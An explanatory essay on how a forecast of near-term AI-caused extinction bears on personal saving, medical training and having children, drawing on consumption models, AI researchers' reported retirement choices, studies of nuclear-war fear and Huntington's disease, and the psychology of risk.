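Economists usually handle uncertain survival by counting the satisfaction from future spending in proportion to the chance of being alive to enjoy it, an approach that goes back to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. In the simplest version, a person divides a fixed sum between now and later. She earns no interest, isn't impatient, and has a probability p of surviving to the second period. She chooses present spending c₁ and later spending c₂ to maximise

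u(c₁) + p × u(c₂)

where u is the satisfaction she gets from spending. The best plan makes an extra dollar worth the same in both periods, once she has allowed for the chance that she won't live to spend the second one. With the form of u that economists most often use, this gives

c₂ / c₁ = p^(1/γ)

Here γ, like σ in the Ramsey rule, measures how much she dislikes uneven spending. If she spends half as much in one period as in the other, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in the poorer period when γ is 1, and eight times as much when γ is 3.

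If she is sure to survive, she saves half her money. When p is 0.4 and γ is 1, she spends 40 cents later for every dollar she spends now, so she saves 0.4/1.4, or 29%. When γ is 3, she spends 74 cents later for every dollar now and saves 42%.

The forecast lowers saving because each saved dollar has a 60% chance of being wasted. But the less a person saves, the poorer she will be if she survives, and the more each dollar would help her then. Someone with no savings would gain so much from the first few dollars that saving them is worthwhile even with only a 40% chance of needing them. A reader replying to *Rational retirement plans* argued less formally that reaching old age with nothing is so bad that a person who expects superintelligence soon should save less but probably not stop. Even someone who gave survival only a 1% chance would save 18% of her money if γ were 3, though only 1% if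 γ were 1.

The evidence favours the higher value of γ. Havranek (2013) examined 2,735 published estimates of 1/γ from 169 studies. Researchers had tended not to report negative or statistically insignificant results, and after he corrected for this, the average for people who own assets was 0.3–0.4. That puts γ between about 2.5 and 3.3, and the saved share between 41% and 43%. He also found that values of 1/γ above 0.8, including γ = 1, conflict with most of the evidence. These studies measure how spending responds to interest rates, and people might respond differently to a risk of extinction.

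The effect is small at lower probabilities. The Irish Times column on whether to bother with a pension assumed a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. In the model, a 10% risk lowers the saved share from 50% to 47% if γ is 1, and to 49% if γ is 3.

Most people are also impatient, which the model ignores. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year, while models of whole economies typically assume about 5%. Adding 5.9 percentage points would more than double the 5% rate but raise the 33% rate by less than a fifth. A very impatient person already does little to prepare for old age, so the forecast gives her less to change.

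### Postponing saving

A person can also stop saving now and start again in 2041 if she is still alive. Our thirty-year-old would have twenty years to save for retirement instead of thirty-five. With no interest, she would have to save 75% more each year to end up with the same amount. If her savings earned 3% a year after inflation, she would have to save about 2.25 times as much, because she would have missed the early years of growth. The decision is therefore partly reversible if she still has a well-paid job at forty-five.

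Saving is more reversible than it looks, at least in the United States. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) addresses people who avoid retirement accounts because they want access to their money. Savers fund a Roth account from income that has already been taxed, and they can withdraw their original contributions early without tax or penalty in several ways, some of which depend on the employer or on leaving the job. The accounts also protect savings from creditors in a bankruptcy. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* argues for saving less if powerful AI is near, but makes an exception when an employer matches contributions. With a dollar-for-dollar match, a saver may come out ahead even after paying the penalty for early withdrawal.

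### Wealth, unemployment and heirs

A person who survives might not need her savings. Elon Musk, quoted in Fortune, said in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years because "It won't matter." He expects AI and robots to make everyone rich. In the model, being too rich to need her savings has the same effect on how much she saves as being dead. If she were that rich in half of the futures she survives, the chance that her savings would matter would fall from 40% to 20%. With γ at 3, she would still save 37%.

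AI could also leave her alive but unemployed. The model so far assumes that she earns nothing in the second period, as in retirement. Suppose instead that she expects the same wage in both periods. If she were sure to survive, she wouldn't need to save. With the sixty-percent forecast and γ at 3, she would like to borrow 15% of a period's wage and repay it later. If she also thought there was a 50% chance that AI would take her later wage, she would save 37% of the first one. The fear of losing her job changes her plans much more than the fear of extinction. According to Mint, one AI safety researcher saves more than he otherwise would because he fears losing his job.

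The competition for wealth that Maresca described is another reason to save, but if every household saves more to get ahead of its neighbours, nobody gets ahead and everyone has less to spend in the meantime. His model leaves out extinction. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model in which safe interest rates fall almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, so her safest savings might earn almost nothing.

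Her choice of investments matters as well as how much she saves. Shares in AI companies should do well in the futures in which AI takes her job, so they can partly insure her against losing it. *Hedging the Singularity*, a 2026 paper that models both extinction and survival, explains that this insurance is incomplete because AI's owners keep part of the gains in private shares that ordinary households cannot buy. No investment helps in the futures that end in extinction, so she should base her choice entirely on the futures that don't.

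Extinction is also harder to insure against than a person's own death. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* analyses someone who can buy annuities, which pay out only while the buyer is alive, at fair prices and with no interest. If each buyer has an independent 60% chance of dying, the insurer can give the savings of the dead to the survivors, who each get $2.50 for every dollar they paid in. A buyer could then put 29% of her money into an annuity and spend the same amount in both periods, whatever her γ. An insurer cannot do this for extinction, because either all its customers survive or none do.

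If a person dies but humanity survives, her children can inherit what she hasn't spent. Growiec and Prettner compare a yearly risk of personal death, m, with a yearly risk of extinction, M. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's spending by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would stop her enjoying it. A person who values her descendants' spending as much as her own, in a family that stays the same size, multiplies it only by (1 − M), because she discounts future spending for the risk of extinction but not for the risk of her own death.

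This leads Growiec and Prettner to a paradox. People who come to believe in a high risk of extinction should care less about the future, and so be less willing to pay for measures that would reduce the risk. The paradox disappears if they are convinced that a particular measure would work, because it would then make the future they had discounted more likely. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* recommends that people who save less give much of the money to causes they care about, such as reducing existential risk, instead of rushing through a list of things to do before they die. It argues that those things will be cheaper and easier later if AI turns out well.

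### A long degree

Studying, like saving, takes time and money now in return for benefits that may never come. Suppose the thirty-year-old is considering eight years of medical training. It would cost her $30,000 a year in fees and lost income, and would raise her earnings by $20,000 a year from age thirty-eight to sixty-five. Ignoring interest, she would pay $240,000 and gain $540,000.

Under the sixty-percent forecast, she has a 39% chance of dying before she qualifies. Her average cost falls to about $190,000, because she may not live to pay all of it, and her average gain falls to about $230,000. The training is still worth more than it costs, but not by much. If it raised her earnings by $15,000 a year instead of $20,000, the forecast would turn it from a good investment into a bad one.

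Automation could easily decide whether the training is worthwhile. About $160,000 of her $230,000 gain would come after 2041, in the futures where humanity survives. If AI had made her qualification worthless by then in half of those futures, her average gain would fall to $150,000, well below the cost. She might reject the training for this reason even if she thought extinction fairly unlikely.

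She can leave the training after any year if the danger seems closer or the skill seems likely to lose its value. She could also wait two years before starting. Waiting would cost her $40,000 in lost earnings at the end of her career without the forecast, but only about $1,000 on average with it, because she might avoid paying for training she wouldn't live to use. Waiting makes sense if she expects to learn much in those two years about how dangerous AI is or which jobs it will take.

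If she waited until 2041, however, she would qualify at fifty-three and have only twelve years of higher earnings. These would just cover the cost of training, so she would have no financial reason to do it.

These sums include only money. Someone who would enjoy the eight years of study gets part of the benefit during them, whatever happens in 2041. The forecast is a stronger reason against studying for someone who dislikes it and wants the degree only for the career. A person who wants to help prevent the catastrophe also has to consider whether they would finish a long degree in time to be useful.

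### Having children

If the forecast is right, a child born now has a 60% chance of dying before age fifteen. If the child would otherwise live to eighty, their expected lifespan falls to about 36 years. A child born later would face less risk, because part of the dangerous period would have passed. If humanity survives the next five years, a child born then would have a 46% chance of dying in the remaining ten years of danger. A child born after fifteen years would face no added risk, but a prospective parent who is thirty now would be forty-five by then.

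Many people, though not all, can wait a few years and still choose whether to have a child. Waiting too long may take away that choice, and parents cannot undo having a child.

Some people think it would be wrong to have a child at such odds. A good parent wouldn't take a child on a trip with a 60% chance of killing them, and a child who doesn't exist yet cannot agree to the risk. A milder version requires only that a child have a good enough chance of growing up, so it might forbid having children at a 60% risk and allow it at 10%.

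Others reply that the trip is a poor comparison, because it would take years of life from a child who already has them ahead. Deciding not to have a child wouldn't give the child those years either. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem. It is hard to say that a decision makes someone worse off if that person wouldn't exist without it. By this reasoning, parents who give a child ten happy years have not wronged the child. Critics object that the same reasoning could excuse creating a child who was certain to suffer terribly. Most defenders therefore add that the life must be worth living, which would depend partly on whether the world ended suddenly or after years of war or hunger.

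People also disagree about whether a child's likely happiness is a reason to have one. Many believe expected misery counts against having a child but expected happiness doesn't count in favour, so for them the forecast can only be a reason against. Those who think every happy life makes the world better see 36 happy years as a reason to have the child, although a weaker one than 80. But their view could lead them not to have children if the time and money a child needs would do more good when spent on reducing the danger to everyone.

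Others give most weight to the parents' freedom and to what children mean to them. They argue that a person who expects to have only a few years left may want to spend them raising a family, and that a disputed forecast gives no one grounds to reproach her. They add that every parent exposes a child to some risk of early death, and that people went on having families in centuries when many children died young. Opponents answer that those parents often had little choice, and that wanting a child doesn't justify every level of risk to that child.

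The forecast also weakens one common reason for having children, the wish to leave something of oneself behind, because children would not survive human extinction. It has less effect on people who want children for the everyday life they would share, because that life would begin when the child was born.

### Whose number to use

Few people accept a single forecast without hearing others. Imagine that three advisers, who seem equally well informed, give probabilities of 60%, 10% and 0.4% for extinction within fifteen years. Their average is 23%. But the geometric mean of their odds, the kind of average that Bates used for his survey, is

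(1.5 × 0.111 × 0.0040)^(1/3) ≈ 0.087

which is a probability of 8%.

The ordinary average is right if exactly one of the three advisers has the correct theory and each is equally likely to be that one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a similar case, in which someone hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and cannot tell which to trust. The geometric method makes more sense if all three advisers are making imperfect judgments of much the same evidence. In tests on hundreds of forecasting questions with known answers, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary average, but forecasters had relevant experience for most of those questions.

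A very low forecast changes the geometric average much more than the ordinary one. If the most optimistic adviser said 0.004% instead of 0.4%, the ordinary average would still be 23%, but the geometric average would fall from 8% to 2%. This is an advantage if the adviser has good reasons for being a hundred times more confident, but a serious fault if he merely chose a number that felt small, as many people seem to do when they answer questions about extinction. If any adviser said zero, the geometric average would be zero, whatever the other two said.

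Another argument for the geometric method is that it gives the same result whether the advisers update on new evidence before or after we combine their forecasts. Suppose all three learn something that they agree is three times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. The geometric result rises from 8% to 21% in either order, while the ordinary average gives 36% if they update first and 48% if we combine first. But this inconsistency comes from continuing to trust the three equally. The pessimist considered the evidence more likely than the others did, so we should trust him more after seeing it. When we allow for that, the ordinary average gives 48% in either order.

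For extinction, the ordinary average seems easier to defend, because the advisers probably disagree about which theory of AI is true, not just about how to read the same evidence. Trusting the advisers equally is harder to justify. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues that predictions about technology are so unreliable that people should discount these forecasts heavily, or even treat them separately from ordinary evidence. Someone partly persuaded by this might give the pessimist a 10% chance of being right and each of the others 45%. Her average would then be about 11%, so changing her trust would matter almost as much as the choice of method. No adviser has a record of predicting extinctions that she could use to decide how much to trust each one.

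The table applies each probability to the earlier examples.

| Chance of extinction within fifteen years | Expected remaining life | Share saved if γ = 1 | Share saved if γ = 3 | Average net gain from the medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (pessimist) | 24 years | 29% | 42% | $40,000 |
| 23% (ordinary average) | 40 years | 43% | 48% | $200,000 |
| 10% (middle adviser) | 46 years | 47% | 49% | $260,000 |
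| 8% (geometric average) | 47 years | 48% | 49% | $260,000 |
| 0.4% (optimist) | 50 years | 50% | 50% | $300,000 |

She would save nearly the same amount at 8% as at 23%, and the training would be well worth doing at either figure. But the choice of method could still decide whether she has a child. If she believes a child's risk of dying in an extinction before age fifteen should be no more than 10%, she would accept a risk of 8% but not 23%.

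## How people respond to the prospect of early death

In November 2026, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and whether their fears had changed how they save. The expert who gave the highest probability pays as much as he can into his retirement accounts, and the one who gave the lowest saves more than he otherwise would because of AI.

### Six researchers and their savings

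The table follows Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the interviews.

| Researcher | Forecast | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless AI development changes course radically | pays the maximum into retirement accounts |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | about 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next two to twenty years | plans for retirement much as he would anyway |
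| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | does not save for retirement |
| David Krueger, Evitable | over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | spends no time on retirement planning |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction in the coming decades, including 5% in the next few years | saves more |
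| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | no number for extinction, which he thinks possible | has not changed his plans |

Yampolskiy's forecast looks far more extreme than Soares's because it covers a century. At a constant rate, a 99.9% chance in a hundred years comes to 6.7% a year, the same as a 50% chance in ten years. Yampolskiy assumes that nobody changes course. With that caveat, the two forecasts imply almost the same yearly danger, yet he and Soares have made opposite choices.

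Yampolskiy argues that even a 0.1% chance of survival is worth preparing for, because he would rather not be poor if it happens. His case is stronger than that, because he will need his savings if he reaches retirement, whether or not humanity lasts the century. If the annual risk is constant, his forecast implies a 25% chance that people will still be here in twenty years. In the two-period saving model with γ = 3, someone with a 25% chance of survival saves 39% of her money, compared with 9% if her chance is 0.1%.

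Soares said on a podcast that he does not save for retirement "right now" and has put nothing for a decade into his 401(k), an employer's retirement account, from Google. Centrum.cz's *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod* dates the interview to 21 October 2026. His statement that he isn't saving is better evidence than the dormant account, which proves little by itself because he left Google in 2014, as Gioino reports, and Americans generally can't keep paying into a former employer's plan.

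His present forecast can't explain why he didn't contribute for most of those ten years. The numbers he once put into Carlsmith's argument implied only a little over 2% a year, and by then he had already gone several years without contributing. Not saving is also costly if the world carries on. Someone who had saved $10,000 a year over that decade, at a return of 5% after inflation, would now have about $126,000.

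Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* contrasts Soares's reason for not saving with Elon Musk's promise of universal wealth. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, objected that greater wealth from AI might not reach everybody, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. This is a good reply to Musk, but it doesn't answer Soares, because the distribution of wealth would matter only if he were wrong about extinction.

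Krueger's fears have affected more than his savings. He has chosen not to have children, and he says he has turned down large sums from technology companies to work against the danger. Gleave worries more about his income. He expects that superintelligent AI could eliminate many jobs, so he saves more and holds shares in companies that supply AI's computing power and memory chips, with about half his portfolio in global index funds. If AI disappoints, he says, the shares will lose money but he will have years of wages to make up the loss. This is the hedge against unemployment described earlier, and it has almost nothing to do with his 15% estimate.

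Mowshowitz keeps planning because humanity might still exist when he is old, and because savings give him and his family security in the meantime. Kirsch thinks an AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years if nobody takes adequate precautions. He understands why some colleagues have stopped saving but wouldn't recommend it, since the future is so uncertain and people can still influence it.

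These six cases show that people with very high forecasts don't necessarily stop saving, but they are too few to show how forecasts and saving are related. Of the five people who gave a number, the two who put extinction above 50% within about ten years are the two who don't plan for retirement. If saving had nothing to do with forecasts, this pattern would still appear by chance one time in ten, and a reader could have noticed other patterns instead. The six also weren't a random sample of worried researchers. A month before the article appeared, Soares had announced that he doesn't save, which may have made him an obvious choice.

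Business Insider cautioned that the six might not represent the field and that readers shouldn't treat their choices as advice. Mint notes that in January Business Insider had asked seven experts on personal finance and AI about retirement, and all of them favoured continuing to save even if AI transforms the economy.

### People who have changed their lives

Since at least 2023, reporters have been finding people who rearrange their lives around AI. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer, who took a gap year from Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety and didn't expect to return. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, was keeping money out of his 401(k) so he could reach it in a disaster. Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, had booked an unusually expensive holiday and weren't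 saving for their children's college.

Only some of these decisions were about dying. Clymer expected AI to take most jobs within twenty years, and wanted to work on safety while that work still existed. Korinek, who used to do the work of a chief financial officer, saw no point in going back to an office. Hendrycks was preparing for a war or other disaster that he would survive, which is a reason to hold money in a different form but not to hold less of it.

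A later Business Insider feature by Rob Price, republished in Chinese by 不懂经 (2026) as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, described more drastic cases. Daniel Kokotajlo told Price that he has less money each year. A researcher whom Price calls Henry saw roughly a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He had sworn off dating and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. He also planned to build a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000, using a pressurised tent and air filters, and stock it with three years of food. A company called Fonix was taking orders for ready-made shelters at $39,000.

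Henry's shelter makes sense only if he thinks some catastrophes would leave survivors. It would help in a pandemic, but would be useless against a superintelligence that wanted the planet's materials or had decided to kill everyone. We can't tell from his behaviour whether part of his 50% is for disasters short of extinction, he is paying for a small chance of escape, or building the shelter makes him feel better.

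Cases like these show that some people make considerable sacrifices to act on their forecasts, but not how many do, because a reporter looking for AI researchers who have changed their lives has little reason to write about one who still saves for retirement and lives as before.

### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Much larger groups of people have lived with a high probability of sudden mass death. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher, and by 1989 the share had fallen to 29% (Russett and Slemrod, 1992, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*). In polls between 1946 and the early 1980s, 63–79% of Americans thought any new major war would have to be nuclear.

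The economist Joel Slemrod thought that fear of nuclear war might lower saving. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1986) added a measure of how threatening nuclear war seemed to a standard equation for the saving rate in the post-war United States. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists think the world is to disaster. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. In every version of the equation, private saving was much lower when the threat seemed greater, and this relationship was unlikely to be due to chance.

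Slemrod did not consider these results conclusive. The clock reflects the opinion of a few editors, who moved it only occasionally, so the post-war period contains few changes to study. Anything else that happened to change along with the clock, such as inflation, taxes or new kinds of pension, could produce a false connection if the equation didn't fully account for it.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared nineteen rich countries. A 10% increase in the share of people who expected a world war went with saving that was 4.1 percentage points lower. This effect is probably too large to be causal. If the 10% means ten percentage points, the fall in American fear between 1983 and 1989 should have raised saving by over nine points, but the American household saving rate fell over those years. Other forces may have offset some increase, but they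 would have had to be very large to offset nine points. The countries also differ in their pensions, age structures and growth rates, and nineteen countries are too few to separate these influences from fear.

Russett and Slemrod improved on this by studying individuals. Their telephone surveys from April and October 1990 asked people how likely they thought nuclear war was and how they were managing their money. Those who feared war more were more likely to be drawing down their savings instead of adding to them. Their saving had also worsened, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. The connection remained after Russett and Slemrod allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

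Comparing individuals removes the differences between countries, but controls can't fully account for general pessimism. People who are gloomy about everything may expect war and also expect to lose their jobs, or feel that planning is hopeless, and so save little for reasons unrelated to war. Following the same people as their fear rose or fell would have given more convincing evidence. Still, fear of war went with lower saving in all three studies, which used different kinds of data with different weaknesses.

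Nuclear war also differs from extinction in that many people would survive it, though they might lose their bank balances. Someone who expects that has a reason to buy land or tinned food instead of bonds, and a survey could record this as saving less. People who expect to survive a disaster but be poorer have a reason to save more, so the lower saving suggests that respondents were mostly thinking of dying or of losing their savings.

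In the Gallup poll, 52% of Americans gave a probability of world war about as high as the one Soares now gives for extinction over the same period. Most of them went on paying mortgages and raising children, though some probably said 50% only because they had no idea.

### Learning of a fatal gene

A genetic test can predict early death much more reliably than a poll or an argument can. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and is always fatal. Each child of a parent with the mutation has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

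In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey compared people who had started with the same 50% risk of carrying the mutation and then learned, from a test or from the first symptoms, whether they had it. Carriers completed less education and less job training. Chow and colleagues cite the most striking figure, a 30-percentage-point drop in college completion. Carriers also took less care of their long-term health and were more likely to smoke, for example.

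This is stronger evidence than the nuclear surveys, because a gloomy temperament doesn't affect who inherits a gene. Both groups also grew up with the disease in the family, so the strain of a parent's illness can't easily explain the difference between them. But early symptoms can include problems with thinking and mood, which could interrupt a degree regardless of what the student expected. People who choose to take the test may also be unusually inclined to plan, and may want to know the result because they intend to act on it.

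The same three researchers published a second article that year, *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, which may be more relevant to extinction. Few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test before they have symptoms, although it is very accurate and costs little compared with what it reveals. Those who hadn't taken it were optimistic about their health, and made decisions such as when to retire as though they didn't carry the mutation. People who knew they carried it behaved quite differently. A large risk of early death therefore changed people's plans very little until it became a near-certainty.

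Someone who hears a 60% forecast of extinction is in a similar position to the untested person. No test can turn the 60% into 100% or zero, and respected people say the true figure is close to zero, so hope is easy to justify. A doctor's diagnosis is hard to dispute, and it changes how friends, employers and insurers treat the patient, which reading a frightening book about AI does not do for the reader.

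The practical consequences differ too. A carrier who expects to die at sixty can stop saving for her seventies, although she may need money for care during a long illness. The thirty-year-old in the earlier example has a similar life expectancy but a 40% chance of living to eighty, so she should cut her retirement saving less than the carrier does. A carrier might also want to leave money to other people, but extinction would kill them too. A carrier can't prevent her disease, whereas someone worried about AI may think, as Krueger and Henry do, that money or work could lower the risk.

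### Why the number is hard to use

A person can accept a probability of extinction and still have little feeling for what it means. Psychologists have studied two likely causes, the size of the disaster and the size of the probability.

People respond weakly to the number of victims. In an experiment from the early 1990s, economists asked Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Those asked about 200,000 birds offered about as much as those asked about 2,000. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found something similar for human lives in 1997. Their participants thought saving a given number of refugees was less worthwhile when the camp was larger.

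In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave more to one named child than to a cause described with statistics about millions of people. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and found no such difference. The bird study is an extreme case, since many later surveys of the same kind found that people offer more for a larger benefit, though the increase is far less than proportional.

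Insensitivity to numbers can help explain why the public doesn't treat eight billion deaths as thousands of times worse than a pandemic, but not why people go on saving. A selfish saver should care only about her own chance of living to spend the money, which doesn't depend on whether she would die alone or with everyone else.

Trouble with probabilities matters more for her plans. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued in 2001 that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. Their participants would pay only somewhat more to avoid an almost certain electric shock than a very unlikely one, but the probability greatly changed how much they would pay to avoid losing a small sum of money. If people respond to extinction as they did to the shock, forecasts of 10% and 60% could feel equally dreadful and lead to the same behaviour, although they produce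 very different results in the saving model.

This finding is also shaky. Many Labs 2, a project in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, tested another result from the same paper: when people chose between cash and a kiss from a film star, the kiss became relatively more attractive if both prizes were unlikely. The laboratories did not find this effect. They didn't repeat the shock experiment, but other researchers have suggested that its result came from asking people to price something they don't normally buy. Extinction has no market price either, so the difficulty could persist even if strong feelings aren't the cause.

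In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three futures from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked extinction as the worst. But most people thought the difference between the first and second futures was greater than the difference between the second and third, which is the loss of the survivors and every generation after them.

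The answers changed when the question drew attention to the future. More people thought extinction uniquely bad if they were told to consider its long-term consequences, and many more did if they were told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and good future. People were also more likely to think extinction uniquely bad in a scenario where everyone became infertile and nobody died early, probably because there were no deaths to distract them. Most people therefore seem able to value humanity's future but don't think of it unprompted.

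The judgment that surprised Schubert and colleagues is reasonable for household planning, because someone deciding whether to open a pension loses nearly as much from a disaster that kills most people as from one that kills everyone. The researchers' experiments are much more relevant to whether voters would pay to prevent extinction.

### Why many people carry on as before

Someone may say that the chance of near-term human extinction is 60% and still not change how she lives. She may not believe the number, or she may believe it but have little reason to act differently. She may also be following habit and the people around her, or she may keep planning for the future because it protects her from a fear that would otherwise spoil her life.

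It would not be surprising if people did not believe their own forecasts, given how much survey answers depend on the form of the question. A researcher could test this by asking about extinction in several ways, weeks apart, and checking whether the answers agree. The loan that Caplan offered is a stricter test, but it works poorly for most people because they have good reasons to refuse it even if they are sincere. A less demanding test would offer people a choice between a modest payment now and a larger one in 2041, and check whether those with high forecasts take the early money more often than equally impatient people with low forecasts.

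If people with high forecasts behave normally because the forecast has little practical consequence, they should behave differently in decisions where it matters a lot. In the saving model with γ at 3, a 10% risk lowers the share a person saves by only one percentage point. If saved shares vary between people with a standard deviation of ten points, researchers would need almost 1,600 people with the forecast and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An ordinary poll that found no difference would therefore not be evidence of disbelief. With a 60% risk, the expected difference is eight points and about 25 people in each group would be enough, but the believers would have to be sincere and otherwise resemble the comparison group, and 25 such people may be hard to find.

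Decisions about long degrees and children show whether someone is acting on the sixty-percent forecast better than savings do, because the forecast can change those decisions completely. A believer can consistently keep her pension and give up an eight-year degree she wanted only for the salary. If she starts that degree without reconsidering it, she probably isn't using her forecast.

Habit is especially powerful in retirement saving. Many employers enrol new staff automatically, and studies of American pension plans have found that far more people then take part, because they save unless they opt out. Someone in such a plan can be terrified of AI and still contribute every month. These savers can usefully be compared with people who have to make an active choice, for example when they change jobs. If high forecasts of extinction lower contributions only among people making an active choice,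 habit explains much of why the others keep saving.

Colleagues can also influence people to stop saving for retirement. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI is common, is titled *no one in my org puts money in their pension*, though one reader replied, "Datapoint: I put money in my pension." In an office where no one saves, a newcomer might stop saving to fit in, without having formed any forecast about extinction. Sharon Korinek had the opposite experience. She told Marketplace that most people looked at her and her husband as if they were crazy. Researchers could follow people who move between workplaces with different saving habits. If their saving changed but their forecasts didn't, their colleagues' influence would be the likely cause.

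Planning may also be a form of protection. Mowshowitz saves partly for his family's security, which they benefit from every year, whatever happens in the end. Avoiding the subject can serve the same purpose. Sagan (1983), writing about nuclear war, thought that most people practised what psychiatrists call denial, because the problem was agonising and they seemed unable to do anything about it. The untested members of Huntington's families fit this description well. They may have disbelieved the odds because believing them was painful, so the explanations can overlap.

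Sagan's account implies that people would face the danger more readily if they had something useful to do about it. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same warning about AI, offering half of them a practical way to help, and comparing how many in each group want to read more and how many change their plans. If planning is what protects people from anxiety, then asking them to imagine giving up their savings should make them more anxious, even if they think they will probably never spend the money.

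Soares has found another way to live with his forecast. In the podcast interview he mentioned C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about the atomic bomb, in which Lewis urged people to let the bomb find them doing ordinary things such as playing tennis. Soares's version was "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties". Following his version would change most people's plans more than following Lewis's, because lobbying could take up a whole career.

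Axios described an online panic in September 2026 as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. The episode could serve as a rough natural experiment. Pension companies and universities could use their records to check whether contributions, withdrawals or applications for long degrees changed after the panic. But interest rates and fears about jobs were changing at the same time, so any change would be hard to interpret unless researchers also knew who had seen the warnings and believed them.

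Polls about fear of AI are a poor substitute for evidence of what people do. Many Harvard undergraduates in the 2024 survey agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but a student who puts that risk at 1% can agree and sensibly change nothing. A useful poll would ask people how likely they think extinction is by a given date, and then what they have done about savings, study or children in the past year. It would ask about extinction and job loss separately, because otherwise someone like Gleave, who saves more because he fears for his income, would look like evidence that people don't take extinction seriously.
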